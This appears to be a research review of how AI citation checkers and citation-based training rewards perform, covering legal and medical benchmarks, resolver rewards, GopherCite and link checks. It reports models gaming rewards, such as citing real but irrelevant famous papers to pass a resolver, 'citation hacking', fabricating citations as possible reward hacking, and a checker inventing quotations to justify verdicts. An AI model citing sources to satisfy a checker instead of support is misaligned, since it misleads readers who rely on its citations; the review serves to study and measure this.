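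Liu and colleagues found that recall was lowest for wrong page numbers in five of the six systems, though they conclude that misrepresentation is the hardest error to detect. Much of the difficulty with page numbers comes from missing data. Official page numbers often appear only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text at all, so the agents couldn't use them to confirm a cited page.

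The 83.2% for misrepresented cases is probably too optimistic. Roughly 260 of the 416 misrepresentations in the benchmark are the one-sentence summaries by older models, and an error about a case's main holding should be easier to catch than a slight overstatement of a holding in the middle of an argument. The non-existent cases are also easier to catch than the ones chatbots invent, since a made-up series of law reports is easy to spot. On the other hand, GPT-5 is well over a year old, and it ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test excerpts, so allowing more steps would probably have raised its recall.

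### False alarms

For every 100 errors in the benchmark, GPT-5 caught about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that point to real errors, was only 40.8%. Claude Code caught about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms, for a precision of 76.1%. Both would be less precise on a carefully written brief. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error, and when errors are rarer, a checker that flags sound citations at the same rate raises more false alarms for each error it catches.

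Some false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of these as wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, apparently because Gemini treated a failed lookup as proof that the case was invented.

A citation checker can mistake many real citations for invented ones if its database is incomplete. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked whether the statutes cited in 400 AI answers about Ukrainian law appeared in a database built from court decisions. With an early, sparse version of the database, between 15% and 21% of the citations seemed to be invented. With a much fuller version made ten weeks later, the figure for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%. All 54 provisions that the sparse version had rejected were real.

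False alarms can also push errors into unchecked claims. When a lookup fails to find a sound but obscure citation, the writer may replace it with a famous case that passes the check but fits the point less well. None of these studies tracks what happens to a citation after it is flagged, so how often this occurs is unknown.

### The right case and the wrong page

Missing page numbers made it hard to tell whether the agents failed to find the right text or misread it. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) removed the need to search by giving models the text. Each model received a paragraph from a court opinion or brief with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no specific page. The model then had to say whether the text supported the claim.

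Verma corrupted real citations at three levels of difficulty. The easy version swapped in a citation from an unrelated document. The medium version used another case cited earlier in the same document, so the subject was similar. The hard version kept the case and changed only the page.

Across 14 model configurations, recall was 93% to 100% for citations to an unrelated case. It was 74% to 93% for the medium version, which Verma could build only for court opinions. For citations to the wrong page, recall fell to 37% to 61% on court opinions and 52% to 83% on briefs. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason at length before answering raised its recall on wrong pages in court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%.

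One passage in the test cites a 1993 decision about a Donald Trump casino for the rule that courts must read statements in context. The rule appears on page 364, but Verma changed the cited page to 371, which is about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 marked the citation as correct and supported its verdict with a quotation that isn't on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 attributed an express statement to the page that wasn't there.

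When GPT-5 missed a wrong page citation for a direct quote from a case, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A simple quote-matching program given the same page would have caught nearly all of those errors.

On court opinions, the share of sound citations wrongly flagged ranged from 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Models with fewer false alarms often had lower recall. Opus 4.6 had the lowest recall on wrong pages, at 36.5%. GPT-4o had the highest, at 60.6%, but wrongly flagged about a third of sound citations.

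Verma then tried a stricter prompt, telling the model to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page and to judge only that page, not the whole case. Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and by 7 to 36 on briefs. False alarms also rose, by 1 to 25 points.

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more suspicious of all citations without making them more selective. This conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recall on court opinions rose 19 points while its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 36%. It doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall rose 15 points while its false alarm rate rose only one point.

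### Why a wrong page is only a partial stand-in

Changing a page number plants an error but leaves the rest of the citation true, which makes it a different kind of error from a misstated holding. The 1993 casino decision does support the rule about context, seven pages before the page cited. A judge who turned to the wrong page would be annoyed, but would find the right one and accept the point. If the brief had claimed that the decision abolished the rule, no page would support that claim.

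The two errors also require different work from a checker. A model can catch a wrong page by reading that one page and noticing that something is missing, but to catch a misstated holding, it may have to read the whole opinion, distinguish the court's ruling from its passing remarks, and decide whether a broad paraphrase goes too far. This could make misstated holdings harder to catch, although blunt misstatements could be easier because the opinion then contains a sentence that contradicts them.

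Three legal analysts who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 88% of them for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the substituted pages may actually support the claim, which would make the true recall slightly higher than reported.

Verma also ran a small test with errors closer to those lawyers really make. The test replaced the right case with an earlier one that the right case either criticises or distinguishes (explains why it doesn't apply). Recall was between 68% and 100%, which tends to contradict Verma's suggestion that such swaps may be harder to detect than wrong pages, although each set of swaps had fewer than 40 examples.

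### Contradicted claims and missing ones

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models catch misstated holdings. Its benchmark contains 3,396 short claims generated from New York decisions. They are the kind lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "holding that" followed by a rule. About a quarter were true. Half contradicted the opinion, for example by reversing the outcome or removing a condition from the rule. The rest described something plausible that the opinion never mentions. Seven models received the full opinion and had to sort the claims into these three groups.

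The models' accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%, much better than the wrong-page results. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported. They accepted 15.4% of the claims that the opinion never mentions, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of such claims. Gemini 3 Flash Preview accepted fewer than 4% of either kind, but it was used to build the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage.

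Models spotted 97% of claims that removed a condition from a rule, an error like that in a brief that extends *Gideon* to civil lawsuits. They spotted 86% of claims that confused the court's ruling with a dissent. The misstatement in *Leiske* is a missing claim, because the cited decision never mentions the principle. So a model used as a checker will probably catch most holdings that directly contradict the opinion, but miss more of those that sound right and don't appear in it.

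Demir and Canbaz found one reason for this in the claims that almost every model wrongly accepted. Some were accurate statements of law that weren't in the opinion itself. The models seem to have relied on legal information from their training. The research tools make the same mistake when they give misgrounded answers.

### How a filter changes the mix

Suppose a model writes briefs containing 1,000 citations, of which 200 are to invented cases and 100 misrepresent real ones. Someone runs a checker and deletes every citation that it flags. If $f$ is the number of invented cases, $m$ the number of misrepresented ones, and $r_f$ and $r_m$ the checker's recall for each, then

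$$\frac{m_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{after}}} = \frac{m}{f} \times \frac{1 - r_m}{1 - r_f}$$

On the five-error benchmark, Claude Code caught 93.5% of invented cases and 66.4% of misrepresented ones. It therefore missed 6.5% of invented cases and 33.6% of misrepresented ones, a miss rate about 5.2 times as high. Before the check, there was one misrepresentation for every two invented cases. At these rates, about 2.6 misrepresentations remain for every invented case after the check.

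| | Invented | Misrepresented | Misrepresented, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| After Claude Code | 13 | 34 | 72% |
| After GPT-5 | 0 | 17 | 100% |
| After a complete citation lookup | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The drafting model made no new mistakes in any of these rows. A better checker can even have a higher share of misrepresentations. GPT-5 leaves half as many misrepresentations as Claude Code, but they make up a larger share of the remaining errors because GPT-5 also removes every invented case.

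Liu and colleagues, Verma, and Demir and Canbaz all tested checkers on fixed text. Their results show filtering, in which the errors that survive depend on how the checkers' recall differs between kinds of error. None of these studies had a drafting model rewrite the flagged citations, so they did not test whether checking pushes errors into unchecked claims.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the correct holding isn't among their options. He took 5,314 passages in which a court cites a case and states its holding, hid the holding, and asked models to pick it from a list. In 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the correct answer with a similar holding from a different case, so the right response was "none of these". Six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages.

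He also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the passages without a correct answer, but it also rejected the list in 26% of the passages that had one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best language model, picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of all passages. Accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed cut that to 9.4%, but raised the share sent to a person for needless review from 3.0% to 12.7%.

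A model is in a similar position to Demir's models if a checker has just rejected its invented case and its search finds no suitable replacement. If it behaves as they did, it will often attach the nearest real case to the claim, which would be displacement. But Demir's models were answering a multiple-choice question, not revising a draft to pass a checker, so his figures show only that the tendency exists.

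## Training a model to cite papers that exist

To find out whether a checker changes the errors a model makes, someone has to train a model against it and then look at what the model cites.

The most direct experiment of this kind is in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student report by Goyal for a 2026 Stanford course. Goyal trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer medical questions with references, using a resolver as the reward. The model had no search tool, so it had to recall every reference from memory, the setting where displacement seems most likely.

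### The resolver and the reward

Goyal adapted the resolver from a free bibliography checker that Abbonato (2026) describes in *CheckIfExist*. Many references carry a DOI, a code that identifies one publication. The resolver looks the code up in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and compares the title it finds with the title the model wrote. A match scores 100, while a DOI that belongs to a different paper scores 50. If the reference has no DOI, or the lookup fails, the resolver searches CrossRef and OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, and scores each candidate:

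$$\text{score} = \frac{2t + a}{3} + y + 0.3j$$

Here $t$, $a$ and $j$ measure how closely the title, authors and journal match, from 0 to 100. The year bonus $y$ is 40 for the right year, 15 for one year off and 5 for two. A reference passes if it scores at least 70 and its title similarity is above 70.

By this formula, a reference with a real title and the right year passes even if every author is wrong, because the title and year alone add up to about 107. Goyal reports that in a test on 47 references, the resolver accepted no fakes and wrongly rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. But it accepted 35 of the 47, so the test included at most 12 fakes, too few to show that it rarely accepts fakes.

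The reward for an answer with $N$ references is

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1 \times \frac{k}{|S|}$$

where $k$ is the number of sentences without a citation and $|S|$ is the number of sentences. An answer with no references gets −1.

Suppose two answers each have eight references and a citation in every sentence. The first cites only real papers, but none has anything to do with the question. Its reward is (8 − 0)/8 = +1.0, the highest possible. The second answer's references are all on the right topic, but two are fabricated, so its reward is (6 − 4)/8 = +0.25. If these two answers came up together in training, the model would become more likely to write the first one.

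Under the same arithmetic, citing famous papers earns more reward. A reference with probability $q$ of passing adds $(3q - 2)/N$ to the reward on average, regardless of its relevance. In an eight-reference answer, a specialist paper that the model recalls correctly half the time lowers the reward by about 0.06, while a landmark paper that it gets right 95% of the time raises it by about 0.11.

The model could also have scored higher at first by citing nothing. An answer with no references scores higher than one with more than two-thirds of its references fabricated, and the untrained model fabricated far more than that. But it kept citing about as many references, averaging 7.2 per answer before training and 7.7 after. It may have omitted references so rarely that training had few such answers to reinforce.

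### Fewer fabrications and more famous papers

Goyal trained the model on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The model did best after 750 training steps. The numbers of fabricated references in this table are calculated from the totals and percentages in the report.

| | Before training | After 750 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | about 990 | about 945 |
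| Real references | 168 | 287 |
| Share fabricated | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| References with a DOI | 54% | 14% |
| Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 68 | 89 |

Further training didn't lower the fabricated share, which had crept back up to 79.7% by the end. An untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the trained model, fabricated 68.5%.

The displacement ratio depends heavily on how many of the new references support their sentences. The trained model produced 119 more real references but only about 45 fewer fabricated ones, partly because it wrote more references overall. If 46 of the additional real references failed to support their sentences, and nothing else changed, the ratio would be above 1. If the total number of references had stayed at its original level, fabrications would have fallen by about 102, and the same 46 failures would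 give a ratio of about 0.45.

Goyal interprets the drop in DOIs as a sign of more careful citing, because an invented DOI often leads to the wrong paper. But the drop could also exaggerate the improvement, since a real paper with a wrong DOI can fail the check, while the same reference without the DOI passes. In one example, about irritable bowel syndrome, the untrained model gave eight references with DOIs. Six failed, four of them because the DOI didn't match. The trained model gave nine references without DOIs, which made them harder to check, and five passed. The lawyer in *Leiske* made a similar change by deleting the quotation marks.

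The evidence for a move towards famous journals is mainly the count for one journal. Goyal considers the move mostly desirable, since experts have examined landmark papers closely. Models also seem to favour the same papers without any such reward. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models chose up to ten papers from random sets of thirty, without seeing the real authors, journals or citation counts. The most popular tenth of papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, against 15.6% expected by chance. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference. A resolver reward may therefore strengthen a concentration that already exists.

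The most suggestive evidence of displacement comes from a question about how cannabidiol, a compound found in cannabis, affects liver enzymes. The untrained model cited a study of this exact effect in healthy volunteers. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which Goyal judged off-topic. But the trained model's reward also fell more on this question than on any other. The reward depends almost entirely on the share of real references, so citing better-known papers evidently didn't reduce fabrication here. Even this example, then, isn't a clear case of one error replacing another.

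### The author's audit

Goyal checked six ways the model might have cheated and found no evidence of four of them. The model didn't reuse the same references across questions, repeat them more often within an answer, mismatch its citation numbers and reference list, or attach four or more citations to a sentence.

In the fifth check, answers with a positive reward averaged only 2.5 references before training, which suggests that they scored well by citing little. After training they averaged 7.5. The sixth check covered where the improvement came from. The share of answers with the lowest rewards, in which every reference was fabricated, fell from 39% to 28%, while the share with a positive reward rose only from 1.9% to 2.5%. Goyal concludes that the gain is real, and adds that the reward improved on 30 of the 40 questions.

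The fifth check is weaker than it looks because its percentages, 1.9% and 2.5% of 160 answers, represent only three and four answers. The other checks make it unlikely that the model tricked the resolver. But a model can pass all six by recalling real papers that don't support its claims. Goyal acknowledges that, at worst, a model could attach real citations to false statements, and expects AI companies' broader alignment training to prevent this. The experiment doesn't test that expectation.

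Goyal ran each training setup with one random seed, used one set of test questions, and didn't train a comparison model for as long without the resolver's reward. Most importantly, Goyal didn't measure relevance across the test set, so the size of any displacement is unknown and could be zero. Someone could estimate it by checking whether each of the 455 real references, 168 from before training and 287 from after, is relevant to the sentence that cites it.

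### Models whose citations no resolver had scored

Goyal's model fabricated most of its references before the resolver had scored any of them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) investigated whether ordinary training encourages this. Training often rewards answers that look well sourced, and a fabricated citation looks real to anyone who doesn't check it.

Naboulsi published the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open models from three families answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. Each family included a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and three later versions from post-training,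 the stages that turn it into an assistant.

Among the post-trained models, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34.2% under a neutral prompt to 73.7% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. The share was about 45% when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning citations, so length explains only part of the rise.

In the first three base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but mostly because they stopped citing anything. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, behaved more like the post-trained ones, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

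On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation also rose during post-training, from 4.8% to 56.7%. Most of the increase came in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example answers. The last stage, which was RLVR in two of the three model families, added almost nothing.

Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on the obscure questions, where a correct citation exists but the model probably doesn't remember it. But it rose about as fast on questions about well-known works. With the original twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect. Adding three more raised this to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

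Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may instead invent sources because they follow instructions better, even when asked for sources they can't look up. Separating these explanations would require changing the reward during training. Goyal changed the reward only to discourage fabrication, which doesn't show what caused it.

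Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without labels showing which citations were real. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%. A reward like this would encourage more citations, whether or not the cited papers exist.

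The study can't show whether errors moved from fabricated sources to misrepresented ones. Naboulsi had planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the language model judging the citations never used that label. But the study does give a reason to distrust resolvers. When Naboulsi checked 20 citations that a database lookup had accepted as real, Naboulsi judged only 12 to be real. The lookup differed from Goyal's, and Naboulsi counted a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, but the result still makes Goyal's rate of zero false acceptances look optimistic.

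### Rewarding support as well as existence

Other developers have included support in the reward, usually by asking a second language model whether the source backs the claim. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and research papers and write long answers with citations. Each citation points to a snippet, a short passage that the search returned. The citation reward is

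$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

For the first term, a judge gives each cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for support and 1 or 0 for relevance. $F_1$ combines the two scores as $2rp/(r+p)$, and the reward uses the average $F_1$ over all claims. The second term, $R_{\text{fmt}}$, is the share of citations that point to a snippet the model retrieved.

This reward reverses the ranking of the two eight-reference answers from Goyal's experiment, assuming each reference goes with one claim and the six real references in the second answer fully support their claims.

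| Answer | Goyal's reward | *DR Tulu* citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight real sources, all off-topic | +1.00 | 0.40 |
| Six supporting sources, two fabricated | +0.25 | 0.75 |

Citations did support the answers better after reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5. Citation recall, which measures how well the cited sources support the answer's claims, rose from 51.6 to 71.6. The benchmark used a different judge from the one used in training, so the model hadn't merely learned to score well with the training judge. The answers also covered more of what the questions called for, and that score rose from 81.4 to 92.4.

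It is less clear how much of this came from the citation reward, because the model also received rewards for the content of its answers. Shao and colleagues split one run in two after 650 steps and kept the citation reward in only one branch. After another 650 steps, the two branches scored almost the same on the literature benchmark, 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without. But both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, and the score combines citation quality with other measures.

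In the main run, Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward at step 650 because it slowed training and no longer seemed to help. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. The model was still rewarded for content during those 2,700 steps, so the drop is what displacement would produce. However, the paper doesn't report the size of the drop, and there was no comparison run for most of that period.

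*MCite-RL* (2026) trained models to answer questions using retrieved documents that include images, and found weak evidence of the opposite effect, in which improvement spills over into unrewarded behaviour. Citation precision rose slightly during training even without a reward for citations, then levelled off. Adding a citation reward raised precision further and also improved the answers.

A system can also limit a model to citing real papers and use the reward to improve its choice among them. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model passages from computer science papers with one citation removed. The model searched a database and could choose only from the results, so it couldn't invent a paper. It earned a reward of 1 for choosing the paper originally cited and 0 for any other.

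Training on 350 passages raised the model's accuracy on 299 new ones from 49.4% to 59.8%. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for finding the right source helps it do so. But suitable papers other than the one the passage's author cited count as wrong, and nobody checked whether the cited paper supported the passage.

### What the judges of support miss

The judge in *DR Tulu* sees only the cited snippets, so it will accept a claim that matches a snippet even if the rest of the paper qualifies or contradicts it. In a separate evaluation on genetic diseases, the judge was instructed that when only a source's title was available, it should accept the source if the title suggested that the paper was relevant. This treats relevance as support, though the judge is supposed to distinguish between them.

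Partial support also earns a lot of credit. If a source is relevant but only partly supports the claim, its $F_1$ is 0.67. An answer containing only such claims would still get a citation reward of 0.8 out of 1.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights, and its instructions let the judge call a statement fully supported when most of the statement's information comes from the snippet. A sentence that accurately describes *Gideon*'s holding on criminal trials could still pass if it included a few words extending that holding to rent disputes.

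Developers have also had to guard against citations that satisfy the judge without helping the reader. Shao and colleagues use extra scoring criteria to discourage models from copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes "citation hacking", in which a model cites every document it retrieved to be sure of including the necessary ones. The paper's reward subtracts points for irrelevant citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives credit for a statement only if the cited web page supports it and the statement connects to the final answer.

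A model may also add a supporting citation to an answer it would have given anyway. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) tests for this by corrupting the cited evidence during training. If the model is using the evidence, it should then become less confident that the evidence is helpful.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably language models judge whether a source supports a claim, before anyone uses those judgments to train a model. They tested eight models on 624 claim-source pairs from one long document with planted errors. The models rejected nearly all claims that reversed the truth and about 86% of those with the subtlest errors, such as partly true statements. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources supported.

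Leung and colleagues didn't train a model with these judges, but they expect the two kinds of mistake to have different effects. A model can learn to exploit a lenient judge, and a judge that is too strict may teach it to cite less. The *DR Tulu* reward creates an incentive to cite less. A claim without a citation gets full marks for support if the judge decides it didn't need one, while a well-supported claim gets none if the judge wrongly rejects its source.

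## Verbatim quotations and working links that do not support the claim

Models that judge whether a source supports a claim sometimes accept unsupported claims and reject supported ones, so many developers rely on simpler tests. A program can tell almost perfectly whether a quotation appears in a document, and fairly well whether a web link opens. Neither test checks whether the source supports the sentence that cites it.

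### Three ways to guarantee a quotation

The simplest method is string matching. A quote matcher compares a finished quotation with the source text, usually after standardizing spaces and line breaks. If someone deletes the quotation marks, as in *Leiske*, the matcher has no quotation to test.

Constrained decoding stops a model from misquoting in the first place. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), after giving every possible next token a probability $p(t)$. Inside a quotation, the program allows only tokens that continue some passage of the source. If $q$ is the quotation so far and $A(q)$ is the set of tokens that follow $q$ somewhere in the document, the model picks each allowed token with probability

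$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A(q)} p(u)}$$

and never picks any other. Suppose the document contains "The sky is blue" and no other sentence about the sky. Once the model has written "The sky is", it has to write "blue", even if it gave "red" a probability of 90%.

In the third method, copying by pointer, the model gives a location, such as sentence 14 of document 2, and ordinary software copies the quotation from there. Willison credits Matt Yeung with an early version called deterministic quoting, and describes the copied text as a form of fact-checking because users can confirm where it came from.

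All three methods leave the same gaps. A report on a drug trial might read: "Deaths fell by 20% in the first month. By the end of the year, both groups had the same death rate." A model could quote the first sentence, leave out the second and conclude that the drug saves lives. The quotation would still be verbatim. It would also be verbatim if the report were describing someone else's claim, which it then rejected.

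Constrained decoding could also cause displacement, because it forces a model that can't find a suitable passage to quote real words from the source, even if they are irrelevant to the claim. Without the constraint, the model may invent a passage, which a string matcher will catch.

### GopherCite

The best early evidence comes from GopherCite, a DeepMind system. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Google Search results. Each answer consisted of a claim, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page. Constrained decoding ensured that the quotation was verbatim. Without the constraint, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after a short round of training on good examples.

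Paid raters then marked each answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

The researchers also tested simpler ways of choosing the evidence. Every row below uses verbatim source text, so all of them would pass a quote matcher.

| Questions | How the answer got its evidence | Plausible and supported |
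|---|---|---|
| Short factual | Correct answer, random sentence from the right article | 3.5% |
| Short factual | Correct answer, first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Short factual | Correct answer, sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| Short factual | GopherCite at its best | 80.0% |
| Short factual | Correct answer, passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |
| Explanatory | Model before this training, constrained quotation | 20.7% |
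| Explanatory | Model before this training, closest-matching passage | 42.1% |
| Explanatory | GopherCite at its best | 66.9% |

The two results for the model before training are consistent with the worry about constrained decoding. Raters accepted 20.7% of the model's answers when it had to write a quotation under the constraint, and 42.1% when it wrote only the answer and a program picked the passage with the closest wording. But the second method also chose among eight candidate answers, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap.

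The improvement to 66.9% came from rewarding support. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on about 33,000 human comparisons of answers, then used it to train GopherCite and to select the best of 16 answers to each question. The mechanical guarantee was already in place and had done little by itself to improve support.

Like the judge in *DR Tulu*, GopherCite's reward model was given only the quoted passage, not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite can cherry-pick, for example by citing one study when several others failed to replicate it.

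### Supported answers that were false

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

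*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three things a reader needs to know about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The page on *Fahrenheit 451* exists and describes firemen burning houses, but a novel is the wrong source for a question about real firefighters.

Menick and colleagues blame part of the problem on the format, which requires a quotation for every answer. Few people bother to write that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model that gives the true answer has nothing to quote. When a suitable page did exist, as with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite found it and answered correctly. Like a rule that every point in a brief must cite an authority, the requirement applies even when no good source exists, and a misleading quotation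 can meet it.

The original Gopher model, which gave no quotations, was truthful on 31.0% of these questions, compared with 22.4% for GopherCite. Gopher's answers were both true and informative on 21.2% of the questions, and GopherCite's on 22.2%. Gopher was truthful more often because it gave true but uninformative answers to about 10% of the questions, which GopherCite almost never did.

The quotation requirement wasn't the only change that could explain this apparent displacement. Menick and colleagues had also given GopherCite a search engine and trained it always to answer directly. When they let it decline the 30% of ordinary short factual questions on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, the share of good answers rose from 80% to more than 90%.

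### Copying by pointer in a current product

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes pointer copying in practice. A developer supplies documents, and software splits them into sentences. The model writes its answer along with the locations of the sentences it relies on, and the software turns those locations into quoted text. An earlier version of the page guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents" and reported that the feature found more relevant quotations than asking the model for them did.

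The example document in the documentation reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." If the model wrote that the grass is blue and pointed to the first sentence, the pointer would still be valid, which is all Anthropic guarantees. Anthropic also warns developers who use the feature to extract particular facts to check that every fact has a value and a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee either.

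### Links that open

Links raise the same problem on a larger scale, because AI search tools and deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, attach dozens of them to an answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten such systems and found that between 5% and 18% failed to open. Between 3% and 13% of the links also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the model had probably invented them. A few may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

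Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

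This experiment came close to measuring displacement. It counted checked errors on the same questions with and without the checker, and the models could replace a dead link with any live one. But nobody read a sample of the linked pages from both sets of answers, so nobody knows how many of the repaired citations support their sentences. The same is true of citations produced under Goyal's reward for citing papers that exist.

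The researchers would also have needed to count claims that lost their links. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question in the main part of the study but 11 in the run with the checker, while Gemini's average hardly changed. The two parts used different setups, so the checker may not have caused the drop.

### Links that open but do not support the sentence

Medical researchers were among the first to test both whether links work and whether the sources support the claims. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, which generates medical questions, collects models' answers and checks each statement against its cited source. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. Rao and colleagues report that only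 40% to 70% of the links worked for models without search. Search therefore fixed the links much more thoroughly than the support.

Newer systems show a similar gap. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports on 130 questions. For every citation, they tested whether the link opened, then asked a language model whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. These are six of the results.

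| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The last column probably understates how often the pages support the text. A link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every earlier sentence without its own link, so an introductory remark could count as an unsupported claim. Language models used as judges are also often too strict. Even the most lenient judge that Leung and colleagues tested would score a flawless report at only about 82%.

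The figures in the middle column are also uncertain. Leung and colleagues found that judges disagreed about relevance most often when a page was on the right topic but had the wrong facts, because the judges' instructions for relevance partly overlapped with those for support.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At least 92% of the links opened at every limit, so a developer who checked only whether links opened would have missed the decline. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

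The two models with the most dead links also had the lowest support scores. If anything, this suggests that better links go with better support, and none of the evidence above shows that they cause worse support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, found a similar pattern. Of three models, GLM-5.1 was the only one that often invented identifiers, mostly for clinical trials. Of its real citations, 57% pointed to the wrong paper, by far the highest share of the three, though it gave only 97. Weaker models probably make more errors of every kind, so comparing models can't rule out that mechanical checking pushes a single model's errors into unchecked claims.

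Across all three models, *OpenBioRQ* found 4,649 citations to real papers or trials. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% didn't support it at all. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%.

Another mechanical check could easily catch some unsupported links. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia said the singer Feist's father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie songs. The link led to a real article, but a program that compared the two dates would have rejected it.

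### AI-written articles on Wikipedia

Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, encountered this problem. Its staff had spot-checked new editors' work since ChatGPT appeared, mainly to make sure the citations were real. In 2025 they used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check all 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, and about half the staff spent a month reading them.

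According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), only 7% of the flagged articles had fake sources, although the staff had expected mainly invented ones. More than two-thirds failed verification because plausible sentences cited real, relevant-looking sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Most of the edits the staff later reverted had looked acceptable at first glance.

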